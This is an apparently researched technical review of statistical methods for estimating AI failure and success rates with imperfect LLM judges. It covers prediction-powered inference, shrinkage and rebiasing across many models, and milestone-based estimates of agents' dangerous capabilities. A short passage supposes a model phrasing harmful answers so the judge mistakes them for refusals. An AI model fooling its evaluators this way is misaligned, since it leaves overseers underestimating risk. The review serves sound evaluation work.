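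| Human labels | No constraint | Both rates fixed correctly | False positive rate fixed at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.2 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

The wrong value makes the estimate about 2.2 points too low, but the constrained estimator still does better than the unconstrained one until the evaluator has about 90 human labels. After that, more labels help the unconstrained estimator but barely improve the constrained one. A two-point error in sensitivity would shift the estimate by only about 0.25 points. As in the Santa Clara survey, the false positive rate matters far more than sensitivity when the true rate is low.

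Limits estimated from the labels are less dangerous because they allow a range of values and narrow around the true rates as more labels are collected. But a 75% interval misses the true rate about a quarter of the time, so at least one of the two intervals misses in roughly 44% of samples. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover limits estimated from the same data.

### Where the method wins and where it fails

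Shen and colleagues compared their estimates with those from PPI++, stratified PPI++, the Rogan–Gladen correction, human labels alone and the unconstrained version of their own method, among others. On Jigsaw, a collection of online comments with human toxicity labels, they estimated how often a small Qwen model misclassified comments, using Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. On SafeRLHF, they estimated how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe replies, using Llama 3.3 70B as the judge.

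The constrained method reduced MSE by up to about 9% on both data sets compared with the best unstratified baselines. The stratified version reduced it by up to about 23% on Jigsaw and just over 30% on SafeRLHF. The gains were largest with the fewest human labels. Both methods also performed better in tests on a third data set, of hate speech. The simulations used 10,000 judge labels, and the tabulated results cover 25 to 100 human labels.

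Since MSE is roughly inversely proportional to the number of human labels, a 9% reduction is equivalent to having about 10% more labels, and a 30% reduction to having about 43% more. Most of the improvement therefore comes from grouping outputs by confidence, and some of it depends on how the evaluator divides the labels among the groups. When each group received labels in proportion to its size, the stratified method kept a clear advantage on SafeRLHF but differed little from strong baselines on Jigsaw. It also wasn't always the best when the limits were very wide, and using three groups instead of two didn't consistently help in simulations.

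The method can be very inaccurate when failures are rare, even with an excellent judge. In one simulation, the true failure rate was 1%, and the judge had a sensitivity of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. With 25 human labels, the constrained estimate had an MSE of 0.0148. Using the human labels alone would give an MSE of about 0.0004, and always answering 0% would give 0.0001. The average estimate was 2%, so a few very wrong estimates must account for most of the error. With 100 labels, the MSE was still 0.006.

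Shen and colleagues warn that the human sample may contain too few failures for a precise estimate. Of samples this size, 78% contain none. The limits for the judge's sensitivity are then just the middle 75% of the uniform prior, from 12.5% to 87.5%, which excludes the true value. At a failure rate of 2% with 100 labels, the method did better than human labels alone, but evaluators don't know in advance which case they are in.

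### Priors in place of hard limits

A hard limit of 8.6% treats a false positive rate of 8.5% as acceptable and one of 8.7% as impossible. A prior can instead make higher rates gradually less likely, and if the prior doesn't rule out any rate, enough data can override it. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) uses flat priors for the sensitivity and specificity of AI judges. For trusted human judges, it uses a prior that favours values near 1 but still allows low ones.

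A Bayesian method can work without modelling the judge's error rates. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) treats each average in the PPI formula as an unknown with its own posterior. The method draws a value from each posterior, combines the values and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. With the weak priors used in the paper, this interval is almost identical to an ordinary PPI interval. Using a Bayesian method therefore adds little precision unless the prior contains useful information.

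They also propose a "chain rule" estimate for judges that give yes-or-no verdicts:

θ = q × (failure rate among flagged outputs) + (1 − q) × (failure rate among passed outputs)

If the judge flags 13% of outputs, and people find failures in 65% of the flagged outputs and 2% of the passed ones, the estimated failure rate is 10.2%. Unlike the basic PPI estimate, this estimate always lies between 0 and 1, because it is a weighted average of two rates within that range.

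In tests on four summarisation and question-answering tasks with 300 human labels, the chain rule's 95% intervals were 5% to 17% narrower than intervals from the human labels alone. Dividing outputs into five groups by the judge's score made the intervals 7% to 29% narrower. Both methods had at least 95% coverage, but coverage dropped to between 86% and 92% when Hofer and colleagues used the same labels to form the groups and to choose how many to have. This is a reason to check the coverage of any method that uses its labels twice, as the constrained method does.

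### When a wrong belief leaves no trace

Supporters of PPI can object that limits on the error rates are assumptions about the judge, and that Angelopoulos and colleagues designed PPI to be valid without such assumptions. They can also object that the data may not show when the limits are wrong.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, show how serious this problem is without human labels. They prove that verdicts from any number of AI judges are compatible with every failure rate from 0 to 100% unless the evaluator assumes something about the judges' errors. If a judge's sensitivity is at least A and its specificity at least B, then the possible range narrows to

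(q + B − 1)/B ≤ θ ≤ q/A

with any end outside 0 to 1 moved to the nearest possible value. Suppose a judge flags 13% of outputs, and the evaluator believes that its sensitivity is at least 80% and its specificity at least 93%. The failure rate must then be between 6.5% and 16.3%. But if the specificity is really 90.8% and the sensitivity 85%, the failure rate is 5%, outside this range. The verdicts can't expose the mistake, because the lower end of the range is never above q and the upper end never below it. Some failure rate will always fit.

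Human labels often provide only a weak check. In the earlier example, an estimate from 100 human labels alone has a standard error of 3 points, so it would rarely reveal a bias of 2.2 points.

Human annotators also make mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that error rates measured against imperfect labels show how often the judge agrees with the annotators, instead of how often it is right. Suppose 2% of outputs are failures, and annotators catch them all but also mark 3% of acceptable outputs as failures. A perfect judge would then appear to have a sensitivity of only about 40%, and collecting more labels would tighten the limits around that wrong value. An evaluator can correct for this if the annotators' error rates are known and their mistakes are independent of the judge's.

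Chen, Rambachan and Tamer recommend estimating the limits from a separate sample, not the one that supplies the judge's flag rate. Ameur and colleagues take a similar position on combining three judges, where the evaluator must assume how strongly the judges' errors are related. In one of their examples, the true success rate is 52.5%. Assuming unrelated errors gives an estimate of 50.2%, while allowing for the actual relationship gives a range of 41.3% to 59.7%. Ameur and colleagues advise evaluators who have no outside evidence for such an allowance to show how the estimate changes with the assumption and not to use the estimate to rank agents.

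The simplest reply to the PPI objection is that a small bias is worth accepting when labels are scarce. Cortinovis and Caron (2025) give another reply in *FAB-PPI*, showing that evaluators can use a prior without giving up coverage. They place the prior on the judge's average error, which PPI subtracts. Among all interval methods with the required coverage, they choose the one whose intervals are shortest on average under that prior. If the judge is about as accurate as expected, the interval is shorter than PPI's. If the prior is wrong, the interval may be longer, but in large samples it still has the required coverage.

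The shape of the prior determines how much of the judge's measured error the estimate removes. Cortinovis and Caron first consider a normal prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation equal to the standard error of the measured judge error. This prior always halves the measured error, so if the judge's rate is 11 points too high, the estimate removes only about 5.5 of them, however many labels the evaluator collects. They recommend a "horseshoe" prior instead, which has a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails. It shrinks small measured errors strongly but leaves large ones almost unchanged, so the method reverts to ordinary PPI when the judge is badly biased.

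With accurate predictions of protein structures, galaxy types and forest loss, both priors gave lower MSE and shorter intervals than PPI++. On genetic data with heavily biased predictions, the horseshoe matched PPI, while the normal prior did much worse. On census data, however, the horseshoe did worse than PPI for one of two quantities when there were few labels. The coverage guarantee applies only to the interval, so it wouldn't protect a release decision based on the point estimate alone from a wrong prior.

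## Estimating many models together

An evaluator who measures one model needs a prior about the judge's errors from outside the data. A leaderboard may use the same judge to score hundreds of models or pairs of models, and the errors measured across them show how large the judge's errors usually are. Two recent methods use this information to reduce the average error or shorten the intervals. Both move each corrected score part of the way back towards the judge's raw score, which is risky for a model on which the judge's error is unusually large.

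### Shrinking corrected scores towards the judge's

PPI++ makes poor use of a judge that is right on average but often wrong about individual outputs. If the judge's false acceptances and false rejections cancel, its acceptance rate on a very large test set is almost exactly the model's accuracy. But PPI++ still uses the human labels to correct for possible bias, so if the judge's verdicts correlate only weakly with those labels, the estimate is little better than one from the labels alone.

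Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, accept some bias to avoid this waste. They compute the PPI++ estimate for each task, such as each model on a leaderboard, and average it with the judge's raw score on the test set:

estimate = w × (PPI++ estimate) + (1 − w) × (raw score), with w = ω/(ω + v)

Here v is the variance of that task's PPI++ estimate, so noisier estimates move further towards the raw score. All tasks share the same ω. At ω = 0 the method gives the raw scores, and as ω grows its estimates approach those of PPI++. Unlike the James–Stein version that pulls every estimate towards the group average, this method pulls each model's estimate towards that model's own raw score, so a model with unusual accuracy isn't pulled towards the others.

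The best ω would minimise the total squared error, which depends on the unknown true values. Li and Ignatiadis minimise an unbiased estimate of it instead. With an unlimited test set, the estimate for one task is

estimated squared error = (2w − 1) × v + (1 − w)² × (PPI++ estimate − raw score)²

This works because the squared gap between the two scores averages b² + v, where b is the judge's bias on the task. Substituting that average into the error estimate gives w²v + (1 − w)²b², the true mean squared error. A computer adds up the error estimates over all tasks for many values of ω and keeps the value with the lowest total. The chosen ω is close to 0 if the gaps are no larger than the noise in the human labels would produce.

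This is another unbiased estimator that can return impossible values. At w = 0, the estimated squared error is negative whenever the gap is smaller than √v. The negative values are harmless here because the method uses them only to compare totals.

Li and Ignatiadis prove that as the number of tasks grows, the average error becomes at least as low as with the best fixed ω, and therefore at least as low as with PPI++ or the raw scores. They tested the method on the average star ratings of 200 Amazon food products, with a language model predicting each rating from the review's text, and on the share of spiral galaxies in 122 groups of images. In each case they gave the method a random 20% of the human labels and treated the average of all the labels as the truth. The table shows mean squared errors multiplied by 1,000.

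| Data | Human labels alone | Predictions alone | PPI++ | Adaptive shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, off-the-shelf predictor | 24.3 | 41.3 | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Amazon, fine-tuned predictor | 24.3 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| Galaxies | 2.1 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The fine-tuned predictor had so little bias that its raw averages beat PPI++, and adaptive shrinkage roughly halved the error of PPI++. With the more biased predictors, adaptive shrinkage stayed closer to PPI++ and improved on it by 13% to 20%.

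These results are averages over tasks. In the galaxy data, adaptive shrinkage had a lower average error than PPI++, but it was more accurate than the human labels alone in slightly fewer groups (67.3%, against 67.7% for PPI++). Li and Ignatiadis left interval estimates to future work, so their method gives a score for each model but no measure of that score's uncertainty.

### Restoring part of the judge's bias

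Ling, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing*, supply the intervals. They treat the judge's biases on the different tasks as draws from one distribution, and estimate that distribution from the measured biases. In the simplest version it is normal, with mean 0 and variance A. If τ² is the variance of the noise in a measured bias, Bayes' rule gives

estimate = raw score − A/(A + τ²) × measured bias

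If A is 0, the judge has no bias on any task, and the estimate is the raw score. If A is very large, the estimate is the fully corrected score. Between these extremes, the method "rebiases" the corrected score by putting back the part of the measured bias that is probably noise.

Suppose a judge reports that a model responds safely to 70% of harmful requests, a raw score of 0.70. On a calibration set, the judge's rate is 0.10 higher than the human rate. Across all the models, the judge's true bias has a standard deviation of 0.02, while the noise in each measured bias has a standard deviation of 0.04. The weight is then

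0.02²/(0.02² + 0.04²) = 0.0004/0.0020 = 0.2

The method subtracts only 0.02 and reports 0.68, where full correction would report 0.60.

The evaluator never observes the true biases, but can estimate A from the measured ones, whose variance is A + τ². In this example, the measured biases would have a standard deviation of about 0.045. Noise alone would give 0.04, and subtracting its variance leaves a standard deviation of 0.02 for the true biases. If the judge is too generous to nearly every model, the method also estimates the average bias and shrinks each measured bias towards it. With an average bias of 0.05, it would subtract 0.06 in this case and report 0.64.

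The rebiased estimate's error has variance σ² + Aτ²/(A + τ²), where σ² is the variance of the raw score. If the test set is so large that σ² is negligible, the 95% interval in the example is 0.68 ± 0.035, less than half as wide as the fully corrected interval of 0.60 ± 0.078.

Ling and colleagues treat the judge's biases as draws from a distribution but make no assumption about how the models' true scores vary. One version of their method assumes the distribution is normal. A more flexible version uses whichever of all possible distributions makes the measured biases most probable. In a simulation where the judge had no bias on half the tasks and a bias of 0.5 on the other half, the normal version's intervals were almost as wide as those of PPI++, and the flexible version's were 19% narrower.

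### Win rates on LM Arena

The main test on language models used votes from LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Ling and colleagues estimated win rates for 298 pairs of models, each with at least 100 votes. Their judge was Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that scores a response by how much people would probably like it. They used a formula to convert the two responses' scores into the probability that a user would prefer the first. In each of 200 repetitions, the method used a random 20% of the votes, or about 20 to 55 per pair. They treated the average of all a pair's votes as its true win rate, though this average is itself a noisy estimate.

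| Method | Average width of 95% interval, in points | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes alone | 36.3 | 95.6% |
| Judge alone | 15.0 | 41.9% |
| PPI++ | 35.4 | 95.1% |
| PPI++, shrunk towards the average win rate | 31.6 | 96.0% |
| Rebiased, normal version | 27.3 | 93.9% |
| Rebiased, flexible version | 25.8 | 90.4% |

The judge's probabilities for individual votes had a mean squared error of 0.337, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, so PPI++ gained almost nothing from them. The judge's averages were still informative enough for the normal version to produce intervals 23% shorter than those of PPI++, which an unbiased method could not have done with such weak verdicts.

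The 90% intervals from both rebiased versions contained the true win rate less often than they should have. Coverage was 88.7% for the normal version and 84.5% for the flexible one.

Part of the explanation is that the judge's averages were much more precise than the measured biases. The intervals then depend on fine details of the bias distribution, which measurement noise blurs. Ling and colleagues prove a bound on the coverage error, but at the noise level in this data it has only n^0.009 in its denominator, where n is the number of pairs. For a million pairs n^0.009 is about 1.13, so the bound is too loose to be useful at any realistic size. They also suspect that 20 to 55 yes-or-no votes are too few for the normal approximation, and they found signs that the judge's bias varied with the noise level, although the method assumes that it doesn't.

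The method did better on the Amazon ratings, where the labelled samples were larger and the predictor was less biased. The flexible version's 95% intervals were 17% shorter than those of PPI++ and contained the true value 98% of the time.

### When the judge is badly wrong about one model

The model with a raw score of 0.70 has a true score of 0.60 if the judge really does overrate it by 0.10. This could happen if the model phrases harmful answers in a way that the judge mistakes for refusals. The rebiased estimate of 0.68 is then 0.08 too high, and the whole interval, from 0.645 to 0.715, lies well above the true score.

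The next table shows how the method performs in this example for different values of the judge's true bias, again with a very large test set. Errors are root mean squared errors in percentage points.

| Judge's true bias | Error with full correction | Error with rebiasing | Coverage of the rebiased 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 4.0 | 0.8 | almost 100% |
| 2 points | 4.0 | 1.8 | 99% |
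| 4 points | 4.0 | 3.3 | 65% |
| 6 points | 4.0 | 4.9 | 5% |
| 10 points | 4.0 | 8.0 | almost 0% |

Rebiasing is more accurate than full correction whenever the squared bias is below τ² + 2A, which here means a bias of less than 4.9 points. If the biases follow the assumed normal distribution, almost 99% of models meet this condition and the intervals have exactly 95% coverage on average. However, the intervals almost always contain the true value for ordinary models and almost never do for the rare badly judged one. For example, average coverage across 100 models is about 95% if the intervals contain the true value 96% of the time for 99 models and never for the other.

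The theorems of Ling and colleagues guarantee coverage only on average. One treats each model's bias as a random draw and averages over the draws. Another treats the biases as fixed and averages over the models. Neither guarantees coverage for models with large biases in particular.

An evaluator screening for dangerous models is often looking for an outlier. A model that fools the judge has a large bias in its own favour, and rebiasing restores most of that advantage. The problem can also arise without deception. The judge from the earlier examples, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, has almost no bias on models that are about 75% accurate, but it overrates a model that is 50% accurate by 10 points. If most models on a leaderboard are near 75%, the weak model has an unusual bias simply because it is weak. Ling and colleagues found no clear link between true scores and biases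 on LM Arena, and a mild one in the Amazon data.

A defender of rebiasing can reply that nobody knows in advance which models are exceptional. With the spreads in the example, about 2.5% of models would have a measured bias of at least 0.10 in either direction, mostly because of noise in the labels. Among models with a measured bias of exactly 0.10, the true bias averages 0.02, so 0.68 is right on average for that group.

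This is correct if the assumed distribution is correct. But a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02 puts a true bias of 0.10 five standard deviations from the mean, so the method almost rules out the case that worries the evaluator. Suppose instead that one model in 100 has a true bias of 0.10, and the rest follow the normal distribution. If a model's measured bias is 0.10, the probability that it is one of the exceptions is about 12%. The posterior mean falls only from 0.68 to 0.67, so reporting it alone would leave out the 12% chance that the true score is 0.60, which could matter a great deal.

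More human labels for the suspicious model would help, because the weight depends on τ². With 16 times as many labels, the noise would fall to 0.01 and the weight would rise to 0.8. If the measured bias stayed at 0.10, the estimate would drop to 0.62. Evaluators can therefore use the ratio of measured bias to its expected spread to decide easily which models should get extra labels.

### Sharing the judge's errors without shrinking the scores

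Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, object that adaptive shrinkage can lower the total error while making inference about any single task invalid. The same objection applies to rebiasing.

Their alternative uses the other tasks to improve the judge and each task's own labels to make the final correction. To evaluate one model, they take the human labels for all the other models and fit a curve that converts the judge's scores into human ones. They run the judge's scores for the target model through this curve and then apply PPI with the target model's labels. If the judge makes unusual errors in scoring this model, the curve will be wrong for it, but PPI subtracts the resulting bias. The evaluator in the example would still get an estimate that averages 0.60, with a wider interval.

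This helps only if the curve isn't a straight line. Emmenegger and colleagues prove that stretching or shifting the judge's scores can't improve on PPI++ in large samples. The variance of PPI++ depends on the scores only through their correlation with the human labels, and stretching or shifting the scores doesn't change that correlation.

Suppose a judge gives scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 equally often, and people accept 0%, 10% and 100% of the outputs with those scores. Replacing 0.5 with 0.1 raises the squared correlation from 0.72 to 0.87. With an unlimited test set, this cuts the variance by more than half and shortens the interval by about a third. A judge that gives only yes-or-no verdicts offers no such gain, because a straight line already fits any two points.

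Emmenegger and colleagues used the method to study whether three language models answered election questions differently when users mentioned their race or party. They made 72 comparisons, each covering 186 questions. For every comparison, people rated how similar 40 pairs of answers were in meaning, and GPT-5 mini rated all 186. Sharing the curve across comparisons gave shorter intervals than ordinary PPI. They didn't have human ratings for every pair, so they couldn't check coverage on this data.

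A simulation tested this with GPT-5 mini's ratings as the truth and GPT-4o mini as the judge. The shared curve gave the lowest errors and the shortest intervals, but with few labels every method's coverage was too low when it used the tuning step from PPI++. Estimating the tuning parameter from the same few labels made the remaining errors look too small. Without tuning, coverage improved and the error of the shared-curve method hardly changed. The guarantee of valid inference for each task therefore holds only for large samples, and 20 to 40 labels may not be enough.

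If the tasks differ too much, a curve from other tasks may fit the target task badly and make the estimate less precise. A second version of the method blends that curve with one fitted to the target task's own labels, which protects against such differences but needs more labels to work well. Emmenegger and colleagues see their approach as compatible with shrinkage, though a combined estimate would lose some of the guarantees for single tasks.

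### Limiting how far an estimate can move

An older remedy is to cap how far shrinkage can move each estimate, as Efron and Morris did for baseball players. They had proposed such "limited translation" rules in 1971 because the usual Bayesian estimate has a high expected error when the true value is far from the prior mean.

In the judge example, the unbiased estimate is the fully corrected 0.60, with a standard error of 0.04. Rebiasing moves it up by two standard errors. A cap of one standard error would limit the estimate to 0.64. With the cap, the mean squared error never exceeds 2τ², however large the judge's bias, so the root mean squared error is at most 5.7 points. Without the cap, the root mean squared error grows in proportion to the bias.

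The cap keeps most of the benefit of rebiasing for ordinary models. If the biases are normal with a standard deviation of 0.02, rebiasing cuts the average squared error by 80% compared with full correction, and the capped version cuts it by 71%. A tighter cap would protect exceptional models more and help ordinary ones less. The capped estimate always falls inside the ordinary 95% interval around the corrected score, which here runs from 0.52 to 0.68. The uncapped estimate also rounds to 0.68 but lies just outside the interval.

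The baseball predictions of Efron and Morris show that limiting shrinkage can improve one player's estimate while increasing the total error. Full shrinkage moved Roberto Clemente's average too far, by 1.56 standard deviations. Capping the movement at 0.68 standard deviations put his estimate at .351, within .005 of his average for the rest of the season. The cap changed the estimates of seven of the 18 players, the top four and the bottom three. But total squared error rose from 5.0 to 5.8, because some players with extreme early averages, such as Thurman Munson, had merely been lucky or unlucky. A slightly looser cap would have reduced the total to 4.5, but nobody could have known that before the season ended.

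## Estimating an agent's success rate from partial progress

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it run commands, write code and browse the web. A developer may need to know how often an agent could carry out a whole cyberattack or set itself up on a new server, but such tasks can be so hard that evaluators never see it succeed. If every test run fails, the agent's partial progress is the main evidence left.

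In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate an agent's success rate from its partial progress. Later that year, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues tested both methods in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, using tasks easy enough for them to measure the success rate directly.

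### Why complete runs are not enough

The obvious estimate is the share of complete runs that succeed. It is unbiased, always lies between 0 and 1, and counts a success however the agent achieves it, but it is imprecise when success is rare. If the true rate is 1 in 400 and the evaluators can do only 100 runs, they will see no success about 78% of the time and estimate 0. Otherwise their estimate will be at least 1%, four times the true rate. The estimate's standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points, twice the true rate. Reducing it to a tenth of the true rate would take about 40,000 runs, and a single run can last hours.

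### Multiplying the success rates of stages

The milestone method divides the task into stages. To set up a Bitcoin wallet, for example, an agent has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address. Evaluators start the agent at the beginning of each stage, with the earlier stages already complete, and count how often it passes. They then multiply the pass rates:

estimate = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_k

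A later stage can start from a human-written solution to the earlier stages, which Phuong and colleagues used, or from the record of a run in which the agent passed those stages itself.

The probability of passing every stage in order is the probability of passing the first, times the probability of passing the second after the first, and so on. If the trials at different stages are independent, the expected product of the measured pass rates equals the product of their expected values. Multiplying the measured rates therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the agent's success rate, as long as the agent can't finish the task without passing every stage in order and the prepared starting points are typical of those it would reach alone.

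Under these conditions the method is much more precise than complete runs. Suppose the task has two stages and the agent passes each 5% of the time, which again gives a success rate of 1 in 400. With 100 trials of each stage, the product of the two measured pass rates has a standard deviation of 0.16 points, compared with 0.5 for 100 complete runs, and it is zero about 1% of the time instead of 78%. The two methods take a similar amount of work, because each stage is only part of the task. Complete runs are less efficient because only about five in 100 provide any evidence about the second stage.

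Højmark and colleagues prove that dividing a task into stages never increases the variance. Their proof uses an approximation, but the result also holds exactly. Let p_i be the pass rate at stage i, p the product of these rates, and N the number of trials per stage. Write x_i for 1/p_i − 1. Then

variance of the product = p² × [(1 + x₁/N)(1 + x₂/N)… − 1]

variance of the share of complete runs = p² × [(1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)… − 1]/N

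Multiplying out the brackets gives the same terms in both formulas, such as x₁ and x₁x₂. The formula for complete runs divides every term by N once. The formula for the product divides x₁ by N, x₁x₂ by N² and so on, so its result can't be larger. Adding stages reduces the standard deviation less and less, however. For the same overall rate and 100 trials per stage, it is 0.08 points with eight equally hard stages and 0.07 with sixteen.

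Engineers use a close relative of this method, subset simulation, to estimate how often a structure will fail. A flood that overtops a 10-metre wall must first pass 6 metres and then 8, so an engineer can multiply the chance of reaching 6 metres by the chance of then reaching 8 and the chance of then reaching 10. The same logic works for a language model if every response has a severity score, as in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026). It may not work for an agent's milestones, because a person chose them and the agent may find a way to succeed without reaching them all.

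### What the milestones leave out

Suppose the prescribed route has two stages, which the agent passes 50% and 60% of the time, so it succeeds by that route in 30% of complete runs. In another 30%, it succeeds in a way the evaluators didn't foresee. Its true success rate is 60%, but the milestone estimate averages 30%. With 100 trials per stage, the estimate's standard deviation is about 4 points, so it looks precise, but more trials would not correct the bias.

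An agent can miss a milestone and still complete the task. It can complete the stages in a different order, as people do with crosswords. There may also be no natural order, for example when fixing several bugs in a program. The agent can also skip a stage by guessing its result, or use a method that the grader doesn't recognise. In one test task about a marathon runner's pace, the evaluators expected the agent to work in kilometres per hour, but it used marathons per hour.

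Prepared starting points can introduce a different error even if there is only one route. Suppose a task has two stages. In 10% of runs the agent begins with a good plan and passes both, and in the rest it begins with a bad plan and passes neither. If the evaluators start each second-stage trial from a human-written solution to the first stage, the agent has to choose a plan again, so it passes each stage 10% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 1%, a tenth of the true success rate. Starting from the agent's own successful first-stage runs avoids this problem, because those runs already contain the good plan. A human-written solution can also make the estimate too high, if it leaves the agent in a better position than it would have reached by itself.

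The choice of estimation method matters most when every trial fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) re-examines "Implement paper", one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, which had four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided trials at every milestone. Using a uniform prior for each milestone's pass rate, Phuong and colleagues put the 97.5% upper limit on the success rate for the whole task below 1 in 2,700.

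By comparison, 40 failures in 40 complete runs, with a uniform prior for the overall success rate, would give an upper limit of about 8.6%. The much lower milestone estimate depends on the assumptions that justify multiplying, above all that the agent has to pass all four milestones. If the agent could do the task 5% of the time by another route, the milestone trials could still have given the same results.

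### Expert help with the wrong weight

For milestones that the agent never passed, Phuong and colleagues used a second method, expert best-of-N:

1. At each step, sample N possible next actions from the model and sort them from most to least probable.
2. Have a human expert choose the first one that seems likely to make progress, and note its position, i.
3. Carry out that action and repeat until the task is done.
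4. Multiply together the weights 1/(i(i + 1)) from all the steps.

The weights come from information theory. The series 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on adds up to 1, so it can serve as a prior for the position the expert will choose. A choice with a prior probability of 1/2 counts as one bit of help, one with a probability of 1/4 would count as two, and the estimated success rate halves with each bit.

Højmark and colleagues point out that expert best-of-N is a form of importance sampling with the wrong weight. Importance sampling draws examples from a distribution in which the event of interest is common, then corrects for this by weighting each example by its probability under the real distribution divided by its probability under the sampling distribution. Suppose 99% of the agent's possible actions at a step would make progress, and the expert picks one of those at random. Each good action is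 then 1/0.99 times as likely as it would be without the expert, so the correct weight is 0.99. Expert best-of-N gives a weight of at most 1/2, even when the expert accepts the first suggestion.

Over ten such steps, the agent would succeed by itself about 90% of the time. Expert best-of-N gives at most 1/1,024, or about 0.1%.

No formula can convert the score into the true success rate. Adding a trivial final step, such as printing "hello world", to an easy task at least halves the score but barely changes the true success rate. With enough trivial steps, an easy task gets the same score as a hard one, even though their success rates differ.

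### Results on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues tested the methods on ten tasks that involved running code, using a terminal, and solving logic and mathematics problems. They chose tasks with a strong natural order, which should favour the milestone method. GPT-4o attempted six of them and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted four. Each task had between two and eight milestones, at which the agent had to submit an intermediate answer.

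They ran each complete task and each stage 100 times, starting later stages from randomly chosen successful runs of the previous stage. They graded the complete runs under two rules. The strict rule required a correct answer at every milestone, in order, and a correct final answer. The outcome rule required only a correct final answer, which is usually what matters in practice. For expert best-of-N, they ran each task three times, with 16 suggestions at each step.

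All figures in the table are percentages.

| Task | Success, strict rule | Success, outcome rule | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 1 | 3 | 0.1 (0.3) | 0.8 |
| Debugging | 30 | 40 | 36.4 (45.2) | 5.0 |
| Marathon pace | 20 | 25 | 17.6 (23.2) | under 0.1 |
| Collatz sequence | 72 | 76 | 66.6 (75.3) | 13.8 |
| Secret Santa | 38 | 48 | 31.7 (39.8) | 1.7 |
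| Scavenger hunt | 46 | 79 | 39.2 (47.7) | 0.4 |
| Food sales | 73 | 95 | 76.9 (84.4) | 5.5 |
| Fibonacci square | 27 | 29 | 24.8 (32.8) | 1.7 |
| Freon volume | 58 | 91 | 55.6 (64.9) | 0.2 |
| Repeated doubling | 96 | 96 | 95.2 (96.6) | 0.4 |

Under the strict rule, which enforces the milestone method's main assumption, the 97.5% intervals contained the measured success rate for nine of the ten tasks. The exception was "agent script", where the measured rate is based on a single success. The estimate for that task also depended on the second stage's starting point. Only seven of the 100 first-stage trials passed, all with poor solutions, and every second-stage trial had to start from one of those solutions. When the researchers started the second stage from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%.

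Under the outcome rule, the measured rate was above the interval's upper limit for seven of the ten tasks. Two of these misses, for "marathon pace" and "Collatz sequence", could easily be chance, since they are less than two points and the measured rates have standard errors of about four. The larger misses are much less likely to be chance. The two grading rules used the same 100 runs, so 33 runs of "freon volume" must have reached the right answer without satisfying all the milestones. Some of these may have followed the expected route but failed to submit an intermediate answer properly, which a dangerous agent wouldn't have to do.

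Expert best-of-N did far worse. Its estimates averaged 3% across the ten tasks, while the agents succeeded 58% of the time. The estimates were this low even though Højmark and colleagues left failed expert runs out of the average, which should have raised them. In "repeated doubling", the agent only had to submit 1, then 2, then 4 and so on. It succeeded in 96% of runs, but the estimate was 0.4%, which is what the formula gives if the expert accepts the first suggestion eight times.

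All 20 estimates were between 0 and 1, so clipping would not have changed them, but all 20 were below the success rate under the outcome rule. For a dangerous capability, underestimating is the unsafe error because it makes the agent look less capable than it is. The relative error can also be large when the success rate is low. For "agent script", the milestone method's upper limit was 0.3%, a tenth of the measured rate.

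### Better uses of partial progress

The milestone method still shows where an agent gets stuck, and it works well when the stages are unavoidable, as in the Bitcoin wallet task. Its bias also matters less when the estimate is high. If the starting points are realistic, an estimate of 40% is good evidence that the agent can succeed at least that often, but a low estimate isn't similarly good evidence that the agent is safe.

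Expert best-of-N works on tasks without clear milestones, and the expert can draw out behaviour that would otherwise be too rare to see. But it takes much expert time, and different experts may choose different actions.

One replacement the researchers tried keeps the expert but changes the weight. At each step, the expert uses the share of suggestions that would make progress as the weight, then continues with the best suggestion. The resulting estimate was 98% for "repeated doubling", close to the measured 96%, but only 24% for "freon volume", and it was below the outcome-rule success rate for eight of the ten tasks. The method treats a suggestion that makes no immediate progress as a permanent failure, although capable agents often recover from mistakes.

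Højmark and colleagues recommend that future work adapt methods from the study of rare physical events, such as weighted ensemble sampling, which biophysicists use to simulate proteins. An evaluator would run many copies of the agent at once, each with a weight. When a copy made progress, the evaluator would duplicate it and divide its weight among the duplicates. When too many copies were similar, the evaluator would merge some and combine their weights. The estimated success rate would be the total weight of the copies that finished the task.

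This method uses partial progress only to allocate computing time. Copies that leave the expected route keep their weight, so their successes still count, and in the earlier example the estimate would average 60%. Poorly chosen milestones make the estimate noisier without biasing it. But if the agent succeeds only by rare routes that nobody foresaw, the method may do no better than ordinary runs. The method also requires software that can save the whole environment midway through a run and restart it with fresh randomness. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) sets the same condition for similar methods in network simulation.

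### Partial progress in newer evaluations

Evaluators still record partial progress, with good reason. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that an agent can demonstrate dangerous capabilities in a run that fails, and that a pass-or-fail score discards this information. But several evaluations from 2025 and 2026 report partial progress as a separate score instead of multiplying pass rates, and some have changed their checkpoints to allow for other routes.

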